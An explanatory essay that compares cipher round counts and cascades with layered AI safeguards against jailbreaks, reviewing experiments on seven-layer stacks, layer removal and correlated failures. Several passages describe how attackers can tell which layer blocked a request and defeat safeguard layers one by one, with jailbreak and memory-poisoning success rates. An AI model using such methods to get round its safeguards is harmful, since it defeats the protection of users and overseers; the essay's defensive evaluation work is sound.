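A low limit on the probability of trails does not guarantee a low limit for differentials either. A differential specifies only the input and output differences, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the trails that connect them. Many improbable trails could add up to a probable differential. The effect is modest over two rounds of AES, where the limit on the average probability rises from 4/2^32 for a trail to 13.25/2^32 for a differential. In 2001 Daemen and Rijmen left open whether trails cluster enough over more rounds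 to weaken the cipher. They also pointed out that some differentials with a probability of at least 2^-127 must exist over any number of rounds, because every input difference has to produce some output difference. They argued that these differentials depend on the key in such a complicated way that finding them is practically infeasible. They called limiting the trails a sound strategy, but one that "doesn't result in a proof of security".

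The same assumption affects the margin, because analysts use it to estimate how many rounds an attack breaks. In *Differential Cryptanalysis in the Fixed-Key Model*, Beyne and Rijmen (2022) showed how to calculate the probability for a fixed key. They found that several published attacks are invalid and that most of the others they examined work only for some keys. Dropping an invalid attack raises the margin, as happened with Twofish, so the assumption can make a cipher look either weaker or stronger than it is.

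The 2^-150 figure also applies only to differential attacks. The designers' own six-round attack works whatever S-box the cipher uses, so the 2^-6 on which the calculation depends gives no protection against it. Daemen and Rijmen based their confidence in Rijndael on a considerable margin against known attacks, and conceded in *The Rijndael Block Cipher* that "it is impossible to make non-speculative statements on things unknown".

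### When more rounds do not help

Cipher designers in the 1990s generally believed that enough rounds would make even a weak cipher strong. In *Slide Attacks* (1999), Biryukov and Wagner described a type of attack that in many cases does not depend on the number of rounds.

In its simplest form, the attack applies when all the rounds are the same, including their key material. Call the round F, and let C be the ciphertext produced by applying F to a plaintext P R times. Suppose a second plaintext P′ equals F(P). Its encryption stays one round ahead of the first throughout, so its ciphertext C′ equals F(C). The attacker then has two input-output pairs for a single round, and can usually recover the key from them without much trouble. Neither equation depends on R. With n-bit blocks, about 2^(n/2) known plaintexts are likely to include a suitable pair.

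TREYFER, a cipher for smart cards published in 1997, takes up 29 bytes of program code and uses the same 64-bit key in the same way in each of its 32 rounds. One motive for the design was the idea that so many rounds would make any attack impractical. Biryukov and Wagner's attack requires 2^32 known plaintexts and as much computation as 2^44 encryptions, and extra rounds would not have made it harder.

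The rounds need not all be identical. Biryukov and Wagner imagined a "strengthened" DES with 64 rounds instead of 16 and two alternating 48-bit keys. They thought conventional attacks would probably fail against so many rounds, so an analyst who knew only those attacks would have reported a large margin. But every pair of rounds is the same as the next pair, and 2^32 known plaintexts and about 2^50 steps of work are enough to find all 96 bits of the key. Their follow-up paper, *Advanced Slide Attacks*, extended the method to some ciphers whose key material repeats every four rounds.

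Extra rounds can even cancel earlier ones. In a cipher built like DES, with an odd number of rounds and round keys that are the same in reverse order, encrypting twice returns the original plaintext, so doubling the rounds would remove the encryption. A similar cancellation occurs in GOST, a Soviet standard that was used in practice. For about one input in 2^32, the last 16 of its 32 rounds leave the data unchanged, and in 2011 this property led to an attack on the full cipher.

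Rounds have to be similar to be counted, but if they are too similar, an attack on one works on all of them. Designers can usually prevent the simplest slide attacks by putting a counter or a different constant into each round. Rijndael's key schedule has such constants. However, one commenter told NIST that only these constants broke the near-symmetry in how the cipher moves its bytes, and that each one was just a single bit in the first eight rounds.

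### MARS and its four kinds of round

The rounds of MARS, IBM's candidate for AES, differ too much for a simple count. Eight of its 16 keyed core rounds are "forward" and eight are "backward", and the 16 unkeyed mixing rounds around them are split the same way.

Analysts had attacks on three reduced versions of MARS: one with 11 core rounds and no mixing rounds, one with five core rounds and all the mixing rounds, and one with six core rounds and six mixing rounds. None of these versions contains another, so r has no obvious value, and the margin of MARS came out anywhere between 31% and 69%.

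Nechvatal and colleagues asked whether MARS was "a 16 round or a 32 round algorithm, or something in between". They concluded that MARS was hard to characterise precisely because it uses different kinds of round, and that ciphers in general have no natural definition of how many rounds have been analysed, or even of how many there are in total.

A design that is hard to measure may still be a good one. The MARS team conjectured that the cipher's mixed structure and variety of operations were a kind of insurance against unknown attacks. Critics replied that the lack of smaller versions severely hampered experiments, and NIST thought the cipher's complexity might have hindered analysis during the competition. The number of broken rounds can't show whether such a cipher is harder to break or only harder to study.

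Comparisons between ciphers are uncertain even when each has uniform rounds. MARS, RC6 and Twofish need two rounds to alter all the data in a block, while Rijndael and Serpent need one. In Twofish the S-boxes depend on the key, so different keys produce different rounds, and NIST thought a security margin might mean less for Twofish than for the other finalists. Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues (2000), in *The Twofish Team's Final Comments on AES Selection*, still used the safety factor, R/r, to compare the finalists. They admitted it was imperfect but thought it the best comparison available.

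### Conditions for a meaningful count

A count of broken and unbroken rounds is a reasonable measure of a cipher's margin under these conditions:

- Every input passes through every round, and later rounds do not cancel earlier ones.
- The attacker sees only what enters the first round and what leaves the last.
- The rounds do nearly the same work, so it hardly matters which ones an analyst removes.
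- The rounds still differ enough, in their key material or constants, that breaking one does not break them all.
- The shortened versions form a single chain, so analysts can rank attacks by how far they reach.
- Each further round greatly increases the work that known attacks need.
- The designer can add rounds without redesigning the rest of the cipher.

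## Deciding what counts as one layer

The AES standard defines a round, so nobody disputes that AES-128 has ten, but no standard defines a layer of AI safeguards. A developer counting layers has to decide whether a ban that comes a day after the harmful answer is a layer, and whether two filters trained from the same model are one layer or two. AI safeguards also don't meet most of the conditions that make rounds countable.

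### Safeguards and the conditions for counting

Each round of a cipher does nearly the same work, whereas the safeguards in an AI defence differ in kind. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, sorts them by six properties, including when a guardrail acts (before, during or after the model generates text), what it uses (fixed rules, a small trained model or a large language model), and how much it examines (individual word fragments, a whole text or a whole session).

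Most safeguards block a request or answer, or pass it on unchanged, so their effects don't accumulate as those of a cipher's rounds do. A single block stops the attack, but a layer that lets a request through doesn't make that request easier for the next layer to catch. The seven-layer stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested has five components that can only block and two that change what the model writes. One of these two is an added instruction that encourages refusal. The other, called a perturbation aggregator, gives the model several copies of the prompt with some characters changed and returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

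It hardly matters which round of AES an analyst removes, but the effect of removing a layer from this stack depends heavily on which layer it is. With all seven layers, an adaptive attack succeeded on about 2% of harmful requests. Without the guard model, a separate language model trained to classify prompts and answers, the attack succeeded on 57%.

A later layer can also undo an earlier one. If a model refuses a prompt but complies with most of the altered copies of it, the aggregator returns an answer the model alone would have withheld. On one of the two models in the experiment, 23 of 100 prompts succeeded only with the aggregator and 12 only without it. Chance could explain that difference, but the mechanism is plausible.

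Some layers don't fit into a sequence. A probe runs while the model is writing. Account monitoring acts afterwards, so a ban can't undo an answer the user has already received.

An attacker never sees the data between two rounds of a cipher, but a chatbot's user can often guess which layer stopped a request. A refusal in the model's own words, a fixed error message and an answer that breaks off halfway each suggest a different layer. Someone who knows which layer blocked a request can work on that layer alone, so the effort of beating several layers adds up instead of multiplying. A lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 30 tries. McKenzie and colleagues (2026), whose work Alotaibi and Ahmed cite, defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence. A developer can make this harder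 by showing the same message whichever layer blocks the request.

Each further round of a cipher greatly increases the attacker's work, but a further layer in an AI defence may add none. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined safeguards into four pairs, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone. One pair, made up of two filters that look for unusual text, let through 72.3% of attacks, compared with 72.0% for the better filter alone.

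Extra layers are easy to install, but they slow the system and can make it refuse more harmless prompts. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, whereas the model alone refused eight. The stack refused 23 of those 83 even though no layer refused them on its own. By contrast, a cipher with four extra rounds added for safety still decrypts every message correctly.

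### Removing layers gives no single chain

The shortened versions of a cipher form a single chain, but an analyst who removes layers from a stack can keep any combination of them. A stack of seven layers therefore gives

2^7 − 1 = 127

non-empty subsets, counting the full stack. If the order of the layers matters too, there are 13,699 possible arrangements.

Filters that read the same unaltered prompt can run in any order, since a request gets through only if all of them admit it. Order matters once a layer changes the prompt or the model's behaviour. For example, an added instruction alters the activations that a probe reads. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore treat the same seven components in another sequence as a different system, and warn that results from one order don't carry over to another. On their main model they attacked each layer alone, four pairs, the stack without its guard model,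 and the full stack, which covers 13 of the 127 possible subsets, each in one order.

This makes the largest number of layers that an attack defeats less meaningful. Suppose one attack defeats layers 1, 2 and 3 of a five-layer stack and another defeats layers 3, 4 and 5. Each leaves a margin of two layers, but together they cover all five, so an attacker has good reason to try combining them. Cryptographers do not expect two different attacks on six rounds of AES to combine into an attack on twelve.

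### Stacking whole ciphers

A stack of safeguards is more like a cascade of ciphers than the rounds of one cipher. In a cascade, the sender encrypts a message with one complete cipher and then encrypts the result with another, using an independent key for each. The ciphers can differ in kind, as safeguards do, and each should provide some security on its own.

DES has a 56-bit key, so encrypting twice with two keys seems to require an attacker to search 2^112 combinations. An attacker who knows one plaintext and its ciphertext can do far better by meeting in the middle. The attacker encrypts the plaintext under every possible first key and stores the results, then decrypts the ciphertext under every possible second key and looks for each result in the list. The correct pair of keys produces a match. The work is

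2^56 + 2^56 = 2^57

operations, only twice the cost of searching for a single key. Because DES blocks have 64 bits, about 2^48 wrong pairs of keys also match by chance, but a second known plaintext eliminates nearly all of them. Even and Goldreich, in *On the Power of Cascade Ciphers*, showed more generally that l × 2^k trials are enough to determine how a cascade of l stages behaves when each has a k-bit key.

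The list would fill more than half a million terabytes. Attackers with less memory need more time, but double DES still gives only about 17 more bits of security than single DES, instead of 56. Triple DES with three keys provides about 112 bits. Gazi and Maurer (2009) showed in *Cascade Encryption Revisited* that for ciphers with fewer possible keys than possible blocks, such as DES, security keeps rising with the length of the cascade, up to a limit.

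Safeguards may have the same weakness if an attacker can work on two layers separately. Someone who has a copy of an input filter, or can see its decisions, can find ways past it before attacking the other layers. The arithmetic doesn't carry over, because a safeguard has no key to search for and so no 2^56 to add or multiply. The attacker also needs a single text that gets past every layer. Fluent wording may get past a filter that detects garbled text, but it doesn't help against a classifier that sorts text by meaning.

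*Cascade Ciphers* (Maurer and Massey, 1993) showed that, under general assumptions, a cascade is guaranteed to be at least as strong as its first cipher only. Many cryptographers had assumed that it was at least as strong as its strongest cipher. The paper's counterexample has a four-letter alphabet and a sender who only ever sends A or B. The first cipher turns A into C and B into D whatever the key, so it hides nothing from an attacker who knows that the sender uses only A and B. The second cipher would hide an A or a B perfectly, because its key determines which of them becomes C and which becomes D. But it always turns C into A and D into B, so the two ciphers together send the message in the clear.

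A cascade of ciphers with independent keys is at least as hard to break as its first cipher. An attacker who is given every key except the first can strip away the later ciphers, but still has to break the first one. Extra information cannot make the task harder, so breaking the cascade without those keys is at least as hard. The keys must be independent because the later ones might otherwise reveal something about the first. If the same key is used twice with the same stream cipher, the second encryption restores the plaintext.

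Some ciphers commute, meaning the sender can apply them in any order with the same result. Any of them can then count as the first, so the cascade is at least as strong as its strongest member. Stream ciphers that add a keystream to the message commute. Maurer and Massey therefore suggested combining several that rest on different design principles, and thought it reasonable to conjecture that such a cascade is usually much stronger than its strongest member.

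Safeguards that only veto, and that all read the same unaltered text, also commute. Any request that gets past all of them would have got past the strictest one alone, so the stack is at least as strong as its best layer. This is a stronger guarantee than the general result for ciphers, but it establishes only one layer's worth of strength, however many layers the stack has. The guarantee fails if one layer rewrites the text before another reads it, because the later filter may then admit a request it would have blocked in its original form. The safeguards also have no counterpart to independent keys. Two filters trained from the same model have no separate secrets, and an attacker who has studied one may already know a good deal about the other.

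With many hash functions, too, combining two unrelated designs is not necessarily safer than using one. Suppose F and G each produce a 160-bit fingerprint, and a developer joins the two into a 320-bit fingerprint. Finding a collision takes about 2^80 trials for a sound 160-bit function and about 2^160 for a sound 320-bit function. In *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions*, Joux (2004) showed that the joined function takes far fewer than 2^160 trials if F is iterated, meaning that it processes a message block by block and carries an intermediate value from each block to the next.

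The attacker first finds two different opening blocks that lead F to the same intermediate value, which takes about 2^80 trials. Starting from that value, the attacker finds two second blocks that again lead to a common value. Choosing either block at each of the two positions gives four messages with the same fingerprint under F. Every repetition doubles the number of messages, so 80 repetitions give 2^80 of them, enough that two will probably collide under G as well. The total is roughly

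80 × 2^80 + 2^80 ≈ 2^86

operations. Adding a third 160-bit iterated function raises the cost to around 2^95, where a designer might have hoped for 2^240.

The attack works even if F and G share no flaw and G is an ideal function unrelated to F. The attacker uses F to find many suitable messages with little computation, then tries them on G. A safeguard that an attacker can beat with little effort and in many different ways similarly adds little protection to the layer behind it. The security of two layers therefore does not necessarily add together just because their designs differ.

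The comparison has limits. Every hash function with a fixed output length has collisions, and anyone can calculate roughly how many trials it takes to find one. Nobody knows how many prompts it takes to get past a given classifier, or whether any number would be enough. An attacker can also compute hashes in private, whereas requests to a hosted AI system pass through the company's servers, where account monitoring may detect repeated attempts.

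Joux found that his attack failed against a proposed extension of RIPEMD, a hash function that runs two computations side by side. The extension swaps some data between the two after each round. Safeguards can exchange information too, as when OpenAI's model refuses more requests from users whom the account monitors have flagged. Such a link may strengthen a stack, but it also makes the linked layers harder to count separately.

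### Independent layers in chemical plants

Chemical engineers have counted dissimilar layers for decades, which is the best reason to think AI developers could too. A plant may rely on its basic design, an automatic control system, relief valves, blast walls and human operators to prevent the same accident. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), describes how to count these layers. Before companies had such a method, they sometimes decided how many layers were enough by "the loudness or persistence of an individual".

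The analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies by the probability that each layer fails when the plant needs it:

accident frequency = cause frequency × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a pump fails once in ten years, and two layers each fail one time in ten, the plant should expect the accident once in 1,000 years. Each layer reduces the risk by a factor of ten. Layers are commonly credited with that reduction, but iFactory's *LOPA Layer of Protection Analysis for Oil and Gas Facilities* treats it as the minimum, and gives failure probabilities from one in ten for the weakest layer to one in 100,000 for the strongest. According to CCPS, some companies simply require a certain number of independent layers. Such a count is very close to the kind of figure an AI developer would like to publish.

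A safeguard counts as a layer only if it meets four criteria. It must be specific to the accident, independent of the cause and of the other layers, dependable enough to justify the failure probability assigned to it, and auditable, so that someone can check that it works. CCPS now lists seven attributes, including security against unauthorised access and control over later changes. Primatech, a consultancy, says that a layer must respond within the time available, even if other layers have failed.

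Engineers give no credit to a layer that depends partly on another. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* calls this rule pessimistic, but acknowledges that treating such layers as independent may be too optimistic. Process Improvement Institute, another consultancy, gives the example of a control system and an emergency shutdown that both close the same valve, so the plant loses both layers if the valve jams. Engineers may claim at most a factor of ten for a layer in the ordinary control system, and may count no more than two such layers in a scenario, according to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*. The rules are still disputed. *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), a paper by originators of the method, criticises "deficiencies and dangerous precedents" in two later CCPS guidebooks.

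*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the same multiplication to a proposed set of safeguards against unlawful acts by AI systems. If the safeguards fail independently, multiplying their separate failure rates gives the probability that an unlawful act gets through the whole set. Correlated failures raise that probability, so the proposal spreads the safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations.

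This argument doesn't account for deliberate attacks, since nobody is trying to make the valve jam. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, points out that an intelligent attacker can probe every layer and aim at its weakest point, and that a sufficiently capable one may get past any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. Chris Leong, commenting on the post, compared such a defence to stopping a tank with a line of six children.

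Models of coincident failure assume that the demands on a system come from some fixed distribution, even if nobody knows what it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this assumption fails when an attacker chooses the demands. A classifier that misses one harmful request in ten on a test set may miss every request that a particular attacker sends, and the classifier behind it may miss them all too.

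The independence rule is still useful against such an attacker, because engineers who follow it look for the same shared components the attacker wants to find. But shared weaknesses can be harder to find in AI models than in a plant, where a shared valve appears on a drawing. Two models may share a blind spot because their training data overlapped, and no diagram of the stack would show it.

### Counting a five-layer stack

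Take an imaginary chatbot with these layers:

1. A rule filter blocks requests that match a list of patterns.
2. An input classifier examines the request.
3. Refusal training makes the main model decline harmful requests.
4. An output classifier, trained from the same base model as the input classifier, examines the answer.
5. Account monitoring reviews each user's activity the next day.

Suppose the best known attack gets past the rule filter and both classifiers, but the main model refuses and the monitoring flags the account. If each component counts as one layer, there are five layers, the attack defeats three, and the margin is two.

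Layers of protection analysis gives a different count. If the accident is a single harmful answer, account monitoring responds too late to count as a layer. It might count in a scenario where the user needs weeks of help. The two classifiers share a base model, so they count as one layer. That leaves three layers: the rule filter, the classifiers and the refusal training.

Layers must also be dependable. If a layer counts only when it fails at most one time in ten, the refusal training of OpenAI's Astra would just qualify, since Astra refuses 91.5% of adversarial cybersecurity requests, but that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which refuses 59%, would not. With a model like Sol, the count in this example would fall to two layers, both of them defeated.

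Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, offers a way to give partial credit. The measure is the number of independent layers that would produce the stack's observed failure rate,

n = ln P / ln g

where P is the share of harmful cases that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. In Yang's tests of safeguards for AI agents, two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have stopped, and both missed 5.2%. The pair was therefore worth about 1.3 layers.

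Suppose the two classifiers here behave similarly, each missing 10% of harmful requests alone and 5% together, and that the rule filter and the refusal training each miss 10% independently. Together, the four then miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.05%, the same as 3.3 independent layers that each miss 10%. Yang did not include an adaptive attacker, so this figure applies to a fixed set of requests.

| Counting rule | Layers | Defeated | Margin |
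|---|---|---|---|
| Every component | 5 | 3 | 2 (40%) |
| Classifiers with a shared base model count once | 4 | 2 | 2 (50%) |
| Only layers that act before the user has the answer | 4 | 3 | 1 (25%) |
| Layers of protection analysis | 3 | 2 | 1 (33%) |
| Yang's measure, without account monitoring | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1 (30%) |

The same stack and the same attack give margins from 25% to 50%, depending on how the layers are counted. Sharing a base model is a weakness, but counting the two classifiers that share one as a single layer raises the margin from 40% to 50%, because the attack had already defeated both. A developer could also reach 50% by splitting the account monitoring into two programs and reporting three unbroken layers out of six, although this would not improve protection.

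The chemical industry's count is the easiest of these to defend, because it is made for a particular harm and gives no credit for a known shared component. It still depends on the three remaining layers being independent. A developer who is unwilling to assume they are independent against an adaptive attacker can count only the strongest layer.

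## Measuring how many layers hold against known attacks

After deciding which components count as layers, a developer calculating the layer margin also needs to know how many of those layers a known attack defeats. The developer can find this out by testing with some layers switched off, much as cryptanalysts remove rounds from a cipher. This takes more tests than removing rounds, because the result depends on which layers are off as well as how many.

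### Testing the stack with layers removed

A reasonable procedure has four kinds of test, each with an adaptive attacker who knows which layers are running:

1. Attack the bare model. Its attack success rate is the baseline that the layers have to bring down.
2. Attack the model with one layer around it, and repeat this for every layer.
3. Attack the stack with one layer missing, and again repeat this for every layer.
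4. Attack the whole stack. The success rate here is the residual.

A stack of n layers needs 2n + 2 tests, or 16 for seven layers. Testing every subset of seven layers, including the empty one (the bare model), would take 128. A developer who counts refusal training as a layer also needs a version of the model without it, since otherwise the "bare" model already has that safeguard. Developers should decide in advance what attack success rate counts as defeating a layer.

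Testing only with existing attacks can give a very misleading count of the layers that hold. *STACK* (2026), a study of a safeguard pipeline by McKenzie and colleagues, reports that existing attacks had a 0% success rate on a set of catastrophic requests, while an attack designed for that pipeline had a 71% success rate. A developer who had tested only with existing attacks would have reported that the pipeline blocked every attack it was tested against.

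Removing a round from a cipher leaves a shorter cipher, with little doubt about how it works. Removing a safeguard from an AI defence is more ambiguous when only some of the traffic goes through it, because the developer can then release that traffic, block it or send it to another component. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) studies this problem in BARBICAN, a gateway that protects AI systems from prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the system reads). For one component, the measured effect of removal varied 56-fold depending on what happened to its traffic and which internal states counted as a block. Of the 19 other layered defences the paper examined, only one came with an explicit statement of what happened to a stage's inputs when the stage was removed. The paper recommends also replacing the component with a dummy that always gives the same verdict. If the results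 stay the same, they never depended on the component's judgement.

A strong layer can also stop every attack before it reaches the layers behind it. *MutMem* (2026) tested a defence for the stored memory of AI agents. Without the defence, planted entries got through for 94 of 100 targets. The first layer removed all of them, so *MutMem* gives no estimate for a later layer that had nothing left to withhold. The procedure therefore tests each layer alone as well as in the stack. Other stacks depend on every layer. In *Spider-Sense* (2026), which checks an AI agent at several stages of its work, removing the check at any one stage clearly raised attack success, by up to 29.9 percentage points.

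A developer who is still choosing layers has many more combinations to consider. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reduces the work by first comparing defences within each stage of the pipeline, then combining only the preferred ones across stages.

### The formula for two layers

Suppose an attack gets past one layer with probability p₁ and past another with probability p₂. If both layers judge the same input, the attack gets past both with probability

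p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. The first term is the familiar multiplication rule for independent layers. The second adds the layers' tendency to fail together.

The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. For two yes-or-no events, the covariance is the probability that both happen minus p₁p₂. The standard deviation of an event with probability p is √(p(1 − p)).

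Take two layers that each miss one attack in ten. If they are independent, both miss one attack in a hundred. If their correlation is 0.5, the probability is

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055

The second layer then fails in 55% of the cases where the first has failed, so it reduces the risk from 0.1 to 0.055, a factor of 1.8 instead of 10.

| Correlation | Both layers fail | Second layer cuts risk by | Worth in independent layers (illustrative) |
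|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 5.3 | 1.72 |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 3.1 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.8 | 1.26 |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 1.3 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1 | 1.00 |

The last column applies Yang's conversion. For a correlation of 0.5, this gives log 0.055 / log 0.1 = 1.26. The figures in this column are only illustrative, since they restate the joint failure rate and add no evidence about the layers.

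For the two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the risk calculated by assuming independence, and a correlation of 0.5 makes it 5.5 times as high. The multiplication rule is off by a larger factor when the layers are better. Two independent layers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000, but with a correlation of 0.5 they miss about one in 200, or 50 times as many.

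The formula does not apply when one layer rewrites the prompt before passing it to the next, because the two layers then check different inputs. The formula also needs a value for ρ, which is hard to measure when an attacker writes a new prompt for every defence.

### Seven safeguards, tested one at a time

Alotaibi and Ahmed followed most of the layer-removal procedure on their seven-layer stack, but the guard model was the only layer they removed from the full stack. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, and they repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, another openly available 2023 model with about seven billion parameters. In three independent runs, the attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests from a public test set.

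Vicuna was the main target because it is only weakly trained to refuse. If an attack never succeeds, nobody can tell whether two layers would have failed together. Cryptanalysts attack shortened ciphers for much the same reason, but a weaker model is a different system, and results from it may not carry over to a stronger one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

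- *Shared vulnerability* is the extent to which the same harmful requests succeed against two layers when the attacker prepares a separate prompt for each.
- *Shared failure* is the extent to which two layers miss the same prompt. The two-layer formula needs this quantity.
- The *residual*, from the test of the whole stack, is what matters to a developer.

None of them can substitute for another. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that in an earlier version of their study they measured shared vulnerability but described the layers as failing on the same inputs.

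They used two kinds of automated attack. The first tried a median of 720 candidate prompts for each request, and the second tried 24. The success rates against Vicuna, with one safeguard at a time, were:

| Safeguard | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Added instruction encouraging refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Probe, early layer of the model | 75% | 21% |
| Filter for unusual word fragments | 74% | 24% |
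| Probe, middle layer of the model | 73% | 21% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

Five of the seven safeguards made no detectable difference against the first attack. The aggregator helped a little, and the guard model stopped almost everything. A developer with only these results would reasonably keep the guard model and might drop most of the rest.

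The second attack was much weaker overall but got past the guard model more than six times as often as the first. It used a thirtieth as many candidates, so greater effort can't explain the difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard model still stopped 81% of these attempts. But 78% of them failed against the bare model, so the guard model added very little. The added instruction, which had been useless against the first attack, reduced success from 22% to 7%.

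If a layer counts as defeated when more than 10% of attempts get past it, each attack defeats six of the seven layers and leaves a margin of one. The surviving layer is the guard model against the first attack and the added instruction against the second, so the two attacks together defeat all seven layers. The full stack's residual of about 2% is less reassuring than it looked, because it comes from the first attack, against which the guard model provided nearly all the protection.

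The rate at which a layer blocks prompts can be just as misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, yet the attacks succeeded almost exactly as often as without it, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A developer can find this out only by giving the same prompts to the bare model.

### Telling shared weaknesses from difficult requests

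Alotaibi and Ahmed then compared which requests succeeded against each layer. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation in shared vulnerability was between 0.49 and 0.65. By itself, this would suggest that the layers share many weaknesses.

But two independent runs of the attack on the bare model, with no safeguard present, agreed just as well, with an average correlation of 0.620. Only five of the 15 pairs exceeded this level, and by at most 0.026, which is less than the spread of 0.094 among the three estimates behind the average. The experiment therefore can't show that any two of the safeguards share a weakness. It doesn't show that they are independent either, since a correlation of 0.6 is far from zero.

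Much of the agreement arises because some requests are easy to get Vicuna to answer, whatever safeguards surround it. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation across the 15 pairs on Vicuna, and 34% on Llama-2, which refuses more readily.

The guard model's correlations with the other layers were much lower, from 0.01 to 0.11. Two layers with very different failure rates cannot have a high correlation, so these low values don't show that the layers catch different attacks. If one layer lets through 3% of attacks and another 72%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.11, which occurs when everything that gets past the stronger layer also gets past the weaker one. The guard model and the filter for improbable text had a correlation of 0.110, so the filter may have stopped nothing that the guard model missed.

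Shared failures were even harder to interpret. When every safeguard was tested on the same 800 prompts with Vicuna, two blocked nothing and returned the model's own answer every time. Their failures had a correlation of 1 with each other and with the bare model's because neither safeguard had any effect, so the figure isn't evidence of a subtle shared blind spot. Two others changed the outcome for at most 30 of the prompts.

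### Attacking the assembled stack

Some layers that are weak alone might still be useful together, so the developer also has to attack the whole stack. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards reduced the first attack's success rate only from 74% to 57%.

Multiplying the six layers' separate failure rates would have predicted that about 14% of requests would get through. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a more careful estimate, counting only the requests that succeeded against all six layers when each faced its own attack. This count includes any correlation between the layers' vulnerabilities, but it gave 47%, ten points below the measured 57%. The best single layer let through 65%, so adding the other five lowered the rate by 8 points, less than half the 18 points the estimate predicted.

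The same estimate was also seven to nine points too low for each of the four pairs they tested. They attribute such gaps to interactions between the layers. Chance in the attack probably explains much of the gap for the pairs. By the two-layer formula, two runs against the bare model, each successful on 74% of requests and with a correlation of 0.620, would both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

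or 67% of requests. That is already seven points below the success rate of a single run, with no layers to interact. In either case, separate tests of the layers made the assembled stacks look safer than they were.

The full seven-layer stack let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with an estimate of 1.7%, and the guard model alone let through 3%. These figures are too close together to show whether the other six layers helped.

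Refusals of harmless prompts also have to be measured on the whole stack. Combining the layers' separate refusal rates gave an estimate that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the estimate was 90% and the stack refused 398. When the full stack was built around Llama-2, it resisted all 300 attacks but also refused all 500 harmless prompts.

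These results come from single-turn conversations with two small, old models, so they don't show how the layers of a large commercial system behave. The grading was also noisy. The automated grader that decided whether each answer was harmful reversed its verdict 4.7% of the time when it judged the same answer twice. A second automated grader agreed with it on 78% to 87% of the answers in samples from the three Vicuna runs. One of the researchers then read 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, and counted 494 successful attacks, while the graders had counted 402.

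Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 74% and 3%, but they could hide small differences between the other layers. The errors aren't always in the same direction. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that their AI judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe.

A more basic limit is that the method becomes less informative as the safeguards improve. If a layer never fails, it has no failures to correlate with those of other layers, and the stack's residual of zero can't show which layers would fail together under a better attack. A cryptanalyst can remove rounds from a strong cipher until an attack works, but a developer with one very strong safeguard has no equally natural way to test a reduced version of it.

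### Redundant software and the independence assumption

Engineers tested the multiplication rule on software in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program to the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method should make failures extremely rare if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

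The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. At least two missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, often from both universities.

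The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method objected so strongly that the two later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Interest in the method has recently revived, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), because language models have made extra versions cheap to write.

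A developer can't easily test the assumption that layers fail independently when the required failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify independence at such low rates. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 attempts and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in a million attempts. A tester would need several million attempts to check this, and an attacker might change methods in the meantime.

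Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough, a result that Yang uses to explain why AI safeguards miss the same cases. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Two versions developed separately then both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this is

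average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is never negative, so the versions do at best as well as independence predicts, and only if every input is equally difficult.

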